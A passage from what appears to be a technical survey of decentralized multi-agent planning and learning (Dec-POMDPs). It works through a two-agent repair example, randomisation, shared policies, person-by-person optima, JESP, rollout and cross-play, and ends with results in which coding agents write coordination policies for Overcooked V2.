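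Goldman and Zilberstein showed in 2004 that this assumption lowers the complexity of the problem from NEXP-complete to NP-complete. The agents must still match their policies to each other, which can take exponential time, but each policy is now short enough to write down. The assumption is easy to violate. In Hammar and Li's model of replicated servers, a faulty replica makes its neighbours more likely to fail. An agent's history therefore contains information about the other replicas, and restarting its own replica changes their chance of failing.

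### Planning from what everyone knows

Many teams have neither of these structures but share some information, such as a public alarm, the time of the last inspection or reports that arrive late. The common-information method of Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2013) uses this by introducing a notional coordinator who knows only the information that all the agents share. Because the right action may depend on something private, the coordinator gives each agent a prescription instead of choosing its action. A prescription is a rule that specifies an action for each piece of private information the agent might have.

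The coordinator doesn't have to exist when the team acts. Its choice depends only on common information, so every agent can compute the same prescriptions and apply its own. The method doesn't exclude any joint policy, since each one amounts to a list of prescriptions for each state of common knowledge. The problem is now a POMDP with a single decision-maker, whose actions are prescriptions. The coordinator can work backwards as a central controller does, using a belief about the state and everyone's private information.

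In the static repair problem with the coin toss, the agents have no common observations. Agent 1's prescription says what to do for each result of the toss, and agent 2's is a single action. The coordinator has eight combinations to compare:

| Prescription for agent 1 | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always repair | 5 | 10 |
| Always wait | 30 | 5 |
| Repair only if its repair costs 4 | 17 | 7 |
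| Repair only if its repair costs 6 | 18 | 8 |

The lowest cost is 5, which confirms the team optimum. If the problem continued and both agents could see what agent 1 had done, the coordinator would account for signalling automatically. If the coordinator told agent 1 to repair only when its repair costs 4, and then saw it wait, both the coordinator and agent 2 would know the result of the toss.

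The method is most useful when the agents' private information stays small. Suppose that two agents, each with two actions and two possible observations, share everything after a delay of two steps. At any moment, each agent has at most two observations that the other does not know, so it has at most four possible private histories and $2^4 = 16$ prescriptions. The coordinator chooses among at most $16 \times 16 = 256$ pairs of prescriptions at each step, however long the problem lasts, although it may still have to plan for many beliefs. If the agents never share anything, their private histories keep growing, and so does the number of prescriptions. The coordinator then has to choose complete policies from the start, and with a horizon of 4 it again has $2^{30}$ to choose from.

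## Independent actions: when choosing separately costs nothing, and when it does

Private information can make a team do worse than a central controller, even when the team uses the best possible policies. Many papers on learning agents instead attribute the gap to the agents acting independently. Acting independently can mean that the agents draw their random choices separately, that they all follow copies of one rule, or that they know different things. Separate draws do no harm as long as the team's only aim is a low expected cost. In the repair problem, where neither agent has private information, giving both agents the same rule can more than double the cost.

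### Why a team need not randomise

In the original repair problem, suppose that agent 1 repairs with probability $p$ and agent 2 with probability $q$, each using its own random draw. Weighting the four costs by their probabilities gives

$$J(p,q) = 30(1-p)(1-q) + 4p(1-q) + 6(1-p)q + 10pq = 30 - 26p - 24q + 30pq.$$

For a fixed $q$, the cost is a straight line in $p$, such as $18 - 11p$ at $q = 0.5$. A straight line is lowest at one of its ends, so agent 1 can never gain by randomising instead of taking the better of its two actions. If both agents start at 0.5, the cost is 12.5. It falls to 7 if agent 1 always repairs, and then to 4 if agent 2 always waits.

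The argument extends to any Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon and finitely many actions and observations. Kuhn showed in 1953 that an agent that remembers its past can make all its random choices in advance. Instead of drawing an action at every step, it draws one complete deterministic policy before the start and follows it. Let $\mu_i(\pi_i)$ be the probability that agent $i$ draws policy $\pi_i$. Since the agents draw separately, the expected cost is

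$$J(\mu) = \sum_{\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n} \mu_1(\pi_1) \cdots \mu_n(\pi_n)\, J(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n).$$

If only agent $i$'s probabilities vary, the cost is a weighted average with one term for each of agent $i$'s deterministic policies. An average is never lower than its smallest term, so agent $i$ can put all its probability on the policy with the smallest term without raising the cost. Once every agent has done this in turn, the joint policy is deterministic and has a cost no higher than the randomised one. There are finitely many deterministic joint policies, so one of them has the lowest cost of any joint policy, which is the team optimum.

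Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, give a shorter proof, following one by Schoute from 1978. They treat $J(\mu)$ as an average over deterministic joint policies, and an average cannot be better than the best policy in it. The theorem guarantees that a good deterministic policy exists, but removing randomness one agent at a time may not find it. For example, if agent 2 starts at $q = 0.9$, agent 1's best choice is to wait, agent 2 then always repairs, and the cost stays at 6.

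Randomising can at best match the best deterministic joint policy. A lemma in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that, in one-step team problems with private observations, if an optimal joint policy randomises, at least two of the deterministic joint policies it mixes are also optimal. The repair problem has only one best joint action, so any randomising raises the cost.

Learning algorithms still often randomise. Amato notes that policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by making small changes to its action probabilities, need policies that allow intermediate probabilities. This requirement applies only to the search for a policy, so it is not a reason for the team to keep randomising after training.

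### A coin that everyone sees

If separate coins are useless, a shared one might still seem valuable, because it lets the agents coordinate their random choices. It did not help with the two lights, and the same reasoning covers every Dec-POMDP. Suppose that all agents see a random signal $\omega$ before they act, and that the signal has nothing to do with the state of the system. For each value of $\omega$ they carry out some ordinary set of local policies $\pi^\omega$, so the expected cost is

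$$\sum_{\omega} P(\omega)\, J(\pi^\omega) \ge J_T.$$

In the repair problem, the agents could toss a coin and let agent 1 repair on heads and agent 2 on tails. Exactly one agent would then repair each time, but the average cost would be 5, compared with 4 if they always sent agent 1.

This holds only if the signal is unrelated to the state. Showing agent 2 the toss that decides whose repair is cheap lowers the cost, but that toss is information about the costs.

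Kuhn's result also assumes that agents remember what they have done. For example, suppose two agents with no memory and no clock succeed only if both choose action A at the first step and both choose B at the second. If the agents are deterministic, each repeats the same action forever, so the team always fails. If each agent tosses its own fair coin at every step, all four choices are correct with probability $1/16$. If both agents use the same coin, the probability rises to $1/4$, because only two tosses need to be correct.

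Oliehoek and Amato call such a shared signal a correlation device and discuss it for agents with a small, fixed number of memory states. The device can have its own state, which changes from step to step. A device that alternated between two values would serve as a clock, letting the team above succeed every time without randomness. Randomness here makes up for missing memory, and a larger deterministic controller can always replace a random one.

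### What identical policies lose

So far each agent could have its own rule. Now suppose that both repair agents must follow the same rule and that nothing tells them apart, so that neither knows its number or which repair is the cheap one. Their probabilities of repairing are then equal, and the cost is

$$J(p,p) = 30 - 50p + 30p^2.$$

This is a curve because changing the rule changes both agents at once. It is lowest at $p = 5/6$, where the cost is $330/36$, or about 9.17. At that value, both agents repair in 25 cases out of 36, exactly one repairs in 10, and neither repairs in 1.

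The deterministic-optimum theorem does not apply when the agents must use identical policies. The best deterministic policy then has both agents repair, at a cost of 10, and a little randomness lowers that cost if each agent draws separately. If both see the same coin flip, they still act identically, so their expected cost is an average of 10 and 30, which is no better than 10.

| Rules | Expected cost | Price of decentralisation |
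|---|---|---|
| Separate rules, agent 1 repairs | 4 | 0% |
| One rule that also reads the agent's number | 4 | 0% |
| Identical policies, separate draws, $p = 5/6$ | 9.17 | 129% |
| Identical policies, no randomness or a common coin | 10 | 150% |

The usual example of this loss is the XOR game, named after the logical operation "exclusive or". Two agents each choose one of two actions and receive a reward of 1 if their choices differ and 0 otherwise. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) show in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a shared policy has an expected reward of at most 0.5, because if both agents choose the first action with probability $\alpha$, they differ with probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$. With separate policies, one agent can always choose the first action and the other the second, for a reward of 1. Fu and colleagues also prove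 that policy gradient learning can find such a pair of policies, whereas value decomposition cannot represent the game's rewards.

The result matters because parameter sharing is common. Training one neural network for all agents lets each agent learn from the experience of all, and it keeps the number of weights small. The shared network can still learn a different rule for each agent if it also receives the agent's number as an input.

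Fu and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where two agents must cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions, so one has to make way for the other. A shared network without agent numbers scored −0.64, while a shared network with agent numbers and a pair of separate networks both reached the best possible score of −0.48. They then compared the same three designs in battles from the computer game StarCraft. The table shows the median percentage of battles won over six training runs, for three of the ten scenarios.

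| Scenario | One network, no number | One network with number | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 35.3 | 89.1 | 44.4 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 79.9 | 88.3 | 11.4 |
| MMM2 | 92.3 | 90.6 | 13.0 |

The separate networks are the least restricted of the three designs, but they won the fewest battles in two of these scenarios. Fu and colleagues think they learned less well because of model size, with more weights to train and less data for each. Breaking symmetry also only partly explains the gain from adding numbers. StarCraft units usually see different surroundings, so a network without numbers can still make them act differently, and in MMM2 the numbers made almost no difference.

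### Are independent policies "structurally suboptimal"?

Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, make a much broader claim. They argue that independent policies themselves, however well trained, are structurally suboptimal. Their leading example has five drones, of which exactly two must climb to relay messages. If each drone climbs with probability $p$, the chance that exactly two do so is

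$$\binom{5}{2} p^2 (1-p)^3.$$

The best choice is $p = 2/5$, which gives a success probability of 0.3456, so the team fails about 65% of the time. Gupta and colleagues present this success rate as the best that independent policies can achieve.

The formula gives all five drones the same probability, but independent policies can differ between drones. If drones 1 and 2 climb with probability 1 and the others with probability 0, the policies are still independent and the team succeeds every time. The joint probability is still a product, $1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 1 = 1$. The limit of 0.3456 therefore applies to identical policies. The probability of any fixed joint action factors in this way, so a team can carry it out without correlating the agents' choices.

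Gupta and colleagues also state a general theorem that some cooperative Dec-POMDPs have a deterministic optimal joint policy that independent policies cannot represent. This is true provided the joint policy can use all the agents' observations, and the two-lights problem is an example. The agents must also have private observations, because agents that all see the same thing can each follow their own part of any deterministic joint policy.

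The paper's proof instead starts with two agents that earn a reward if their actions match. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that independent policies solve this game perfectly. They then add a hidden state, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and give the reward only if both actions equal the state. Neither agent observes the state, so they succeed at most half the time. The proof compares this with a policy that has access to the state and always succeeds. A central controller with only the agents' observations would also succeed at most half the time, as would agents with a shared coin flip, so the team loses half its reward because it can't observe the state.

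A further theorem concerns teams that learn a value for each joint action and then let each agent maximise its own part of that value. In the example, the joint action (0, 0) is worth 3 and (1, 1) is worth 2. The agents choose (1, 1) because their local parts favour action 1 and they ignore a correction term that depends on both actions. Two independent policies can carry out (0, 0), since it is a fixed joint action, so the loss comes from how the agents derive their actions from the value.

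The remaining theorems compare probability distributions. Gupta and colleagues consider $N$ agents of which exactly one must act. Their target policy picks this agent uniformly at random, and no independent policy can reproduce that distribution. They measure the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and infinite if the approximation gives zero probability to an outcome that the target allows. According to the theorem, the divergence is at least $\log N$, but this bound is too high. For five agents, the calculation in the proof gives a minimum of $4\ln(5/4)$, about 0.89, while $\ln 5$ is about 1.61.

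More importantly, a team can diverge widely from the target and still earn a high reward. If agent 1 always acts and the others never do, the team earns the full reward every time, although its divergence from the target is infinite. The target is only one of many optimal policies, and a team maximising reward has no reason to imitate it. Similarly, the proof that the paper's new class of policies is strictly larger than the independent class shows that the new class contains more distributions, but not that it achieves a lower cost.

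In one of the paper's experiments, choosing separately does reduce the team's chance of success. Six agents each see a private number between 0 and 1, and the team succeeds only if exactly the two agents with the highest numbers act. If each agent acts whenever its own number is above 2/3, the team succeeds with probability 0.329. Assigning roles in advance does not help, because a fixed pair has the two highest numbers only once in 15 cases. A controller that saw all six numbers would always succeed, so most of the loss comes from each agent seeing only its own number. Gupta and colleagues give 0.329 as the limit for all independent policies, but they again derive it by assuming equal probabilities and do not prove that unequal rules cannot do better.

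The existing methods that Gupta and colleagues tested succeeded between 23% and 45% of the time. Their own method, which combines all agents' observations before any agent acts, succeeded 95.7% of the time. Deep coordination graphs succeeded 45% of the time, above the supposed limit. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to chance effects and training signals, but they also say that coordination graphs can pass messages during execution, so a limit for agents that share nothing would not apply to this method.

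### Agents without names

Assigned roles work only if each agent can tell which role is its own. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) study agents that cannot, because they run the same program, receive the same input and have no identifiers. Angluin proved in 1980 that such agents cannot take on different roles deterministically. Communication alone does not change this. Two agents in the same state send each other the same message, so they end up in the same state again and act identically, however many rounds they exchange.

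Random bits break the deadlock. Each agent draws a string of $k$ random bits and broadcasts it, and the agents then take roles in the order of their strings. This works if no two strings are equal. For $n$ agents the probability of that is

$$\frac{2^k (2^k - 1) \cdots (2^k - n + 1)}{2^{nk}}.$$

Patil and colleagues prove a limit on how often $n$ agents with $k$ bits each can succeed in the XOR game, where there are $n$ actions and all agents must choose different ones. Five agents can succeed at most 20.5% of the time with 3 bits each, and 99.0% of the time with 10 bits each.

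In the repair problem, two nameless agents could exchange strings of $k$ random bits and let the one with the higher string repair. They do not know whose repair is cheaper, so this repair costs 5 on average. If the strings are equal, each agent can independently repair with probability 5/6. The expected cost is then about $5 + 4.17/2^k$, which is 9.17 with no bits, 7.08 with one and 5.52 with three, and approaches 5 as $k$ grows.

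Patil and colleagues trained six existing methods with shared policies on the two-agent XOR game. All six succeeded half the time when the agents sampled their actions from the learned probabilities. They never succeeded when each agent took its most probable action, because that action was the same for both. Patil and colleagues' proposed method, in which agents exchange random numbers, succeeded every time, as did an existing method in which the agents choose in sequence.

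The obvious alternative to random bits is to give each agent a label. The rule "repair if you are agent 1" is the same program for both agents, uses no randomness and costs 4, one less than the best achievable with unlimited random bits. Fu and colleagues found the same on the bridge, where adding the agent's number was enough to reach the best score. Patil and colleagues claim no advantage for their method where a fixed ordering of the agents is available, and they accept that differences in the environment can serve the same purpose. In the repair problem, the rule "repair if your machine has the lower repair cost" would also work if each agent knew its own repair cost. In one of Patil and colleagues' tasks, collecting food that reappears at random places, agents did about as well without the random ordering as with it.

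The argument therefore applies to teams where nobody can assign labels and the agents' situations are too similar to tell them apart. Most engineered systems fall outside it because their agents already have labels, such as a server's address or a robot's serial number. Labels are less convenient when the team size changes, because a network trained with four labels has learned nothing about a fifth.

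### When correlated randomness does help

Common randomness cannot lower a plain expected cost, because that cost is an average over joint policies. It can help a great deal when the problem has a different objective or an added condition.

| Problem | No randomness | Separate draws | Common randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents against an attacker: chance of success | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Repair problem, each agent repairs at most half the time: cost | 30 | 12.5 | 5 |
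| XOR game with an entropy bonus of weight 0.1: reward plus bonus | 1 | 1.00 | 1.07 |

#### An opponent who adapts

Suppose an attacker closes one of two sites, and the team succeeds only if both its agents go to the open one. The attacker knows the team's policies but not the results of its random draws. If the team's plan is fixed, the attacker closes the site the agents will visit. If the agents independently choose the first site with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the attacker can limit their chance of success to the smaller of $pq$ and $(1-p)(1-q)$, which is at most $1/4$. If both instead follow a shared fair coin toss that the attacker cannot see, they succeed half the time. The averaging argument fails here because the attacker's choice depends on the whole mixture of plans. Each plan in the mixture would fail if the attacker knew the team had chosen it.

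The team-maxmin value is the best result such a team can guarantee when its members randomise separately. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) traces the idea to von Stengel and Koller's 1997 work. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) points out that a team whose members can correlate their choices is equivalent to a single player. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016) shows that in a game with $n$ players, including the opponent, and $m$ actions each, a correlated team may get $1/m$ where an uncorrelated one gets $1/m^{n-1}$, a ratio of $m^{n-2}$. With four team members and three sites, the success rates are 1 in 3 and 1 in 81. The ratio is never larger than $m^{n-2}$ in one-step games, and an algorithm can find separate policies that stay within this bound in polynomial time.

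#### Limits on averages

A team may also have to keep some other average within a limit. Suppose that neither repair agent may repair more than half the time on average, perhaps to spread the wear on its tools. Without randomness, each agent must always wait, at a cost of 30. If the agents randomise separately, their best policy is to repair with probability 0.5 each, which costs 12.5 because they often both repair or both wait. With a common coin they can take turns, which reduces the cost to 5, the lowest that even a central controller could achieve under the same limits.

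The earlier argument fails here because "agent 1 always repairs" and "agent 2 always repairs" each violate the limit, and only their mixture satisfies it. *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (2023) states the general problem, in which a team minimises one expected total cost while keeping others within bounds. For such problems, *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (2025) shows that, with finitely many observations, a team that randomly draws one complete set of local policies at the start can match the long-run behaviour of a team that randomises jointly at every step using common information. If the machines fail repeatedly and both agents can count the failures, they can replace the coin with strict alternation, which also keeps each agent to half the repairs.

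#### A bonus for variety

Many learning algorithms add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. The bonus keeps agents exploring and can preserve several good solutions instead of one. If the reward in the XOR game also includes 0.1 times the entropy of the joint action, agents with a common coin can switch evenly between the two successful joint actions and earn $1 + 0.1 \ln 2$, or about 1.07. Agents with separate draws cannot mix those two joint actions without also producing the two failures. At this weight the bonus does not make up for the failures, so their best policies are almost deterministic and earn about 1.00.

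The entropy gap between correlated and independent policies grows with the number of solutions. Fu and colleagues study a game in which $n$ agents must each choose a different one of $n$ actions, so $n!$ joint actions succeed. A correlated policy can choose evenly among them, for an entropy of $\ln(n!)$. An independent policy that always succeeds has zero entropy, because any agent that varied its action would sometimes collide with another. With four agents, 24 of the 256 joint actions succeed. Separately trained policies settled on one of them, while agents that chose in sequence and saw the earlier choices used all 24. Both earned the full reward, so the extra variety is useful only to a designer who wants more than one solution.

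## Individually optimal policies that are jointly poor

In the original repair problem, where each agent may have its own policy, the team can reach the central optimum of 4. If its cost is higher, either the team has settled on a poor pair of policies or the two agents are following different plans. A pair can be poor even when each agent's policy is the best response to the other's.

### Person-by-person optima

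When Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, began the formal study of organisations, he started with the team because it was a particularly simple form. Team theory distinguishes two senses in which a joint policy can be optimal. It is a team optimum if no other joint policy costs less. It is a person-by-person optimum if no agent can lower the cost by changing only its own policy:

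$$J(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \le J(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every local policy } \pi_i,$$

where $\pi_{-i}^*$ stands for the policies of all the other agents. Every team optimum is also a person-by-person optimum, but the converse is false. Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, use the term interchangeably with Nash equilibrium, the game theorists' name for a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

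In the repair problem, the cost is 6 when only agent 2 repairs. It rises to 10 if agent 1 also repairs, or to 30 if agent 2 stops. The team can lower the cost to 4 only if both agents change at once.

There is also a randomised person-by-person optimum, where agent 1 repairs with probability $p = 0.8$ and agent 2 with probability $q = 13/15$, about 0.867. The cost formula from the previous section can be rewritten as

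$$J(p,q) = 9.2 + 30\,(p - 0.8)\left(q - \tfrac{13}{15}\right).$$

If either agent keeps to its probability, the product is zero and the cost is 9.2 whatever the other does. But if agent 1 repairs slightly more often and agent 2 slightly less often, the product is negative and the cost falls. This balance is fragile because once both probabilities are slightly off, each agent has a reason to move further away.

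| Person-by-person optimum | Cost | If agent 1 alone switches | If agent 2 alone switches | Price of decentralisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only agent 1 repairs | 4 | 30 | 10 | 0% |
| Only agent 2 repairs | 6 | 10 | 30 | 50% |
| Repair with probabilities 0.8 and 0.867 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 130% |

Person-by-person optimality becomes a weaker guarantee of good joint performance as teams grow. Sanjari and Yüksel (2018), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, study the limit of infinitely many agents who minimise an average cost. A change by any finite number of agents does not affect this average, so even a very bad joint policy can be person-by-person optimal.

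### Radner's theorem

For some teams, checking one agent at a time is enough. Radner proved this in 1962, in the journal version of a paper that had circulated since 1955, Radner and Marschak's *Team Decision Problems*. As Sanjari and Yüksel state the theorem, a joint policy is a team optimum if:

- The team is static.
- The cost is a convex and differentiable function of all the agents' actions taken together, whatever the random state turns out to be.
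- The expected cost has a lower bound and stays finite when the policies change slightly.
- The joint policy is stationary. Given what an agent has observed, the derivative of the expected cost with respect to its own action is zero.

A function is convex if its value at any weighted average of two points is no greater than the same weighted average of its values at those points. In a static team, the first-order effect of a joint change on the cost is the sum of the effects of each agent's own change. At a stationary policy, each of these effects is zero, so no small joint change lowers the cost to first order. If the cost is convex, the policy therefore minimises it, and if the cost is strictly convex, no other policy does.

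Agents can also get stuck at a jointly poor choice when the shared cost is convex but not differentiable. Suppose two agents lower the ends of a platform from heights $u_1$ and $u_2$, neither below zero, at a cost of $2|u_1 - u_2| + u_1 + u_2$. This cost is convex but has a kink wherever the heights are equal. At heights of 5 and 5, the cost is 10. If one agent lowers its end by 1, the height terms fall by 1 but the tilt term rises by 2, so neither agent moves, although together they could reach a cost of 0. If the tilt term were $2(u_1-u_2)^2$ instead, lowering one end by 0.1 would reduce the height terms by 0.1 and add only 0.02 for the tilt, so the agents could lower the platform by taking turns.

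The repair problem is static but not convex. Halfway between "only agent 1 repairs" and "only agent 2 repairs", which cost 4 and 6, each agent repairs with probability 0.5 and the cost is 12.5, well above the average of 5. The cost is linear, and so convex, in each agent's own probability, but the theorem requires convexity in both probabilities together. Problems with on-off choices, such as repairing or restarting a machine, often fail to meet this requirement for the same reason.

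In most control problems the first condition fails as well, because agents act repeatedly on a system that others observe. In Witsenhausen's problem, the cost is smooth and convex in the two actions, but agent 1's action changes what agent 2 observes. The best linear rules give a cost of 0.96. If agent 2 keeps its linear rule, agent 1's cost is quadratic in its action, and its best reply is to multiply the state by a fixed factor $\alpha$. If agent 1 keeps that rule, agent 2's best estimate is linear because everything it has to estimate is Gaussian. At $\alpha \approx 0.958$ the two rules are best replies to each other, so neither agent can improve on 0.96 alone, even with a nonlinear rule, although they could reduce the cost to about 0.167 by changing both rules together.

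Evstigneev, Vanaei and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Team Problems and Stochastic Programming*, study convex team problems in which each agent knows everything known to the agents before it in a given ordering, and in which actions do not alter the probabilities of random events. They show that, under some further conditions, a planner can replace each limit on information with a price. The planner then solves the problem as if every agent knew everything, but pays whenever an action depends on facts the agent would not have. At the right prices, the team's best policy is also a best policy in this easier problem.

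### The order of updates

Agents can search for a good joint policy by repeatedly choosing the best reply to each other's current policy. Suppose both repair agents start by repairing, at a cost of 10. Each would do better to wait, since the other is repairing anyway. If both switch at once, nobody repairs and the cost is 30. Each then sees that the other is waiting and goes back to repairing. If they keep switching at the same time, the cost alternates between 10 and 30 forever, even though each agent's choice is the best reply to the other's previous policy.

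If the agents take turns, the first to move waits and the other finds that it should keep repairing.

| Starting point | Agent 1 moves first | Agent 2 moves first | Both move at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both repair (10) | 6 | 4 | 30, 10, 30, … |
| Both wait (30) | 4 | 6 | 10, 30, 10, … |
| Only agent 2 repairs (6) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only agent 1 repairs (4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The better order depends on where the agents start, since agent 2 should move first if both are repairing, and agent 1 if both are waiting. Taking turns guarantees that the cost never rises. If agents change only when the change lowers the cost, the process must stop, because there are finitely many deterministic joint policies. The cycle can also be broken by having each agent reconsider with probability 1/2 in each round. Exactly one of them then moves in half of all rounds, so the cycle lasts two rounds on average.

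Agents that learn from experience rarely compute exact best replies, and learning simultaneously creates further problems. In the climb game, for example, a partner's exploration makes the best joint action look bad.

### Alternating best response

In *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, Nair, Tambe and colleagues applied turn-taking to Dec-POMDPs in a method called joint equilibrium-based search for policies (JESP). A planner starts with a random joint policy, fixes every policy except one and finds the best reply for the remaining agent. It repeats this for each agent in turn until no agent's policy can be improved while the others stay fixed, so the result is a person-by-person optimum.

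For two agents with two actions, two observations and a horizon of 4, finding a best reply means searching one agent's $2^{15}$ policies instead of all $2^{30}$ joint policies. Nair and colleagues reduce this search further with dynamic programming. Once the partner's policy is fixed, the other agent faces an ordinary POMDP, which can be solved backwards from the last step. The agent has at most 85 histories of its own actions and observations, with two actions to compare at each.

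The "state" in this POMDP has to include what the partner has observed, since that determines what the partner will do. In Nair and colleagues' test problem, two agents stand before two doors, one of which hides a tiger. An agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Opening the tiger's door costs 50 if both agents open it and 101 if one opens it while the other listens, so an agent needs to know what its partner is likely to do. After both have listened once and agent 1 has heard the tiger on the left, its belief is:

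| Tiger | Partner heard left | Partner heard right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |

An ordinary belief would contain only the row totals, 0.85 and 0.15. The extended belief grows with the horizon because the partner's possible histories multiply, so each best reply still takes a lot of computation to find in long problems.

In the worst case, the exhaustive version of JESP visits every joint policy, as a full search would, though Nair and colleagues found it could do much better in practice. It can also stop at a poor local optimum, so they suggest restarting from other random policies or perturbing the result to look for a better one. In the repair problem, a search in which agent 1 always moves first reaches 4 from two of the four deterministic starting points. One random start therefore succeeds with probability $1/2$, and at least one of five succeeds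 with probability $31/32$, about 97%. Problems with many poor optima need far more restarts.

### Agent-by-agent rollout

JESP produces complete policies before the team acts. Bertsekas's rollout instead improves decisions during operation, starting from a base policy $\mu$ that the team already has. Let $J_\mu(s')$ be the expected cost of following the base policy from state $s'$ onwards. With two agents and no discounting, the method chooses at state $s$:

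$$\tilde a_1 \in \arg\min_{a_1} \mathbb{E}\left[C(s, a_1, \mu_2(s)) + J_\mu(s')\right],$$

$$\tilde a_2 \in \arg\min_{a_2} \mathbb{E}\left[C(s, \tilde a_1, a_2) + J_\mu(s')\right].$$

Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 will follow the base policy, while agent 2 knows agent 1's new choice. To estimate each expectation, the agents can simulate many futures in which all agents follow the base policy after the current step. Ordinary rollout instead compares every joint action, which quickly becomes impractical as the team grows.

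Bertsekas proves that the new policy is never worse than the base policy. Agent 1's choice cannot raise the estimated cost, because agent 1 could have kept its base action, and the same holds for agent 2. Backward induction from the last step extends the argument to the whole horizon. The method needs a shared view of the state, so the guarantee does not carry over directly to a Dec-POMDP.

If the base policy is a person-by-person optimum, agent-by-agent rollout cannot improve it. Starting from "only agent 2 repairs", its cost stays at 6, while ordinary rollout compares all four joint actions and finds the one that costs 4. Bertsekas speculates that such base policies are unlikely in practice, because a base policy is usually a simple hand-written rule. This is less reassuring if the base policy comes from a learning method that has stopped at a person-by-person optimum.

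In problems with more than one step, ordinary rollout is not necessarily better, because it too evaluates each choice assuming that the team will return to the base policy afterwards. *Multiagent Rollout with Reshuffling for Warehouse Robots Path Planning* (2022) describes the general comparison between the two methods as still open. Some policy-gradient methods also update agents in sequence, for a similar reason.

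### Agreeing on a plan

Each of these searches produces one joint policy, and a planner then gives each agent its part. If each agent instead computes its own plan and there are several optimal joint actions, the agents may take their parts from different ones. Boutilier described this coordination problem in 1996 for agents that all see the state and know the model.

If each repair costs 4 and each agent independently picks one of the two optimal plans at random, exactly one agent repairs half the time, at a cost of 4. They both repair a quarter of the time, at a cost of 8, and both wait a quarter of the time, at a cost of 30. The average cost is 11.5.

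Boutilier's simplest remedy is a convention. The agents agree in advance on an order of agents and an order of actions, and among the optimal joint actions they choose the one that comes first. If agent 1 comes before agent 2 and "repair" before "wait", agent 1 repairs and the cost is 4. The agents don't need to exchange messages when they act, but they need the same orderings and the same names for each other. Assigned roles work similarly. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, give the example of players in an informal football match agreeing beforehand who will play in goal.

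With the original costs of 4 and 6, there is only one optimal plan, so two agents that compute it exactly from the correct costs need no convention. If each mistakenly assigns the lower cost to the other's repair, both wait and the cost is 30.

If the agents have not agreed on which of them is agent 1, they do better to hedge than to commit. When each repair costs 4 and both agents repair independently with the same probability $p$, the expected cost is $30 - 52p + 30p^2$. The minimum is about 7.47, at $p = 13/15$. A shared convention would reduce this by 3.47, and committing separately to arbitrary plans would increase it by 4.03.

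### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that learn together often develop conventions without anyone choosing them. This does no harm as long as the team stays together. Researchers test how far the agents depend on such conventions by training several teams separately and then mixing their members. Self-play is the result of a team with its own members, and cross-play is the result of a mixed team. For two teams with joint policies $\pi$ and $\rho$, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score as the average over both ways of mixing them. With costs in place of rewards, this is

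$$XP(\pi, \rho) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_1, \rho_2) + J(\rho_1, \pi_2)\right].$$

Suppose that, with the original costs, one repair team has learned to have agent 1 do the repair and another has learned to have agent 2 do it. Their self-play costs are 4 and 6, an average of 5. If the teams swap partners, both agents repair in one mixed team, at a cost of 10, and neither repairs in the other, at a cost of 30. The average cross-play cost is therefore 20, although no agent's policy was bad with its own partner.

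Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, measured this effect in a task where four agents start in the middle of a small grid and should each reach a different one of four destinations. The destinations can be assigned in 24 ways. Independent PPO, a standard method in which each agent adjusts its own policy by policy gradient, scored 990 in self-play and 77.4 in cross-play. Missing observations cannot explain the drop, because every agent sees the whole grid.

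Kang and colleagues addressed this by training an agent with partners that follow different plans. They produced these partners by penalising visits to certain states, which forced the partners to find other ways of completing the task. The resulting agent scored 982 in self-play and 957.2 in cross-play. The training made it compatible with other agents while lowering its self-play score by less than 1%.

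The gap is also large in richer games. Chirra and colleagues compare methods on Overcooked V2, where players cook and deliver dishes in a shared kitchen. Their approach uses coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. Each agent had two hours to write a policy as ordinary code, test the policy with copies of itself and revise it, and was instructed to make it work with independently written partners. The finished policies used only local observations and private memory, and did not call the language model while playing. The table gives average scores (higher is better) for ordinary self-play training and for policies written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

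| Kitchen layout | Self-play training: own partner | Self-play training: partner from another run | Coding agent: own partner | Coding agent: partner from another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 200 | 196 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 195 | 40 | 212 | 203 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | 134 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | 158 | 130 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 | −81 | 174 | 172 |
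| Test-Time Wide | 194 | −30 | 231 | 218 |

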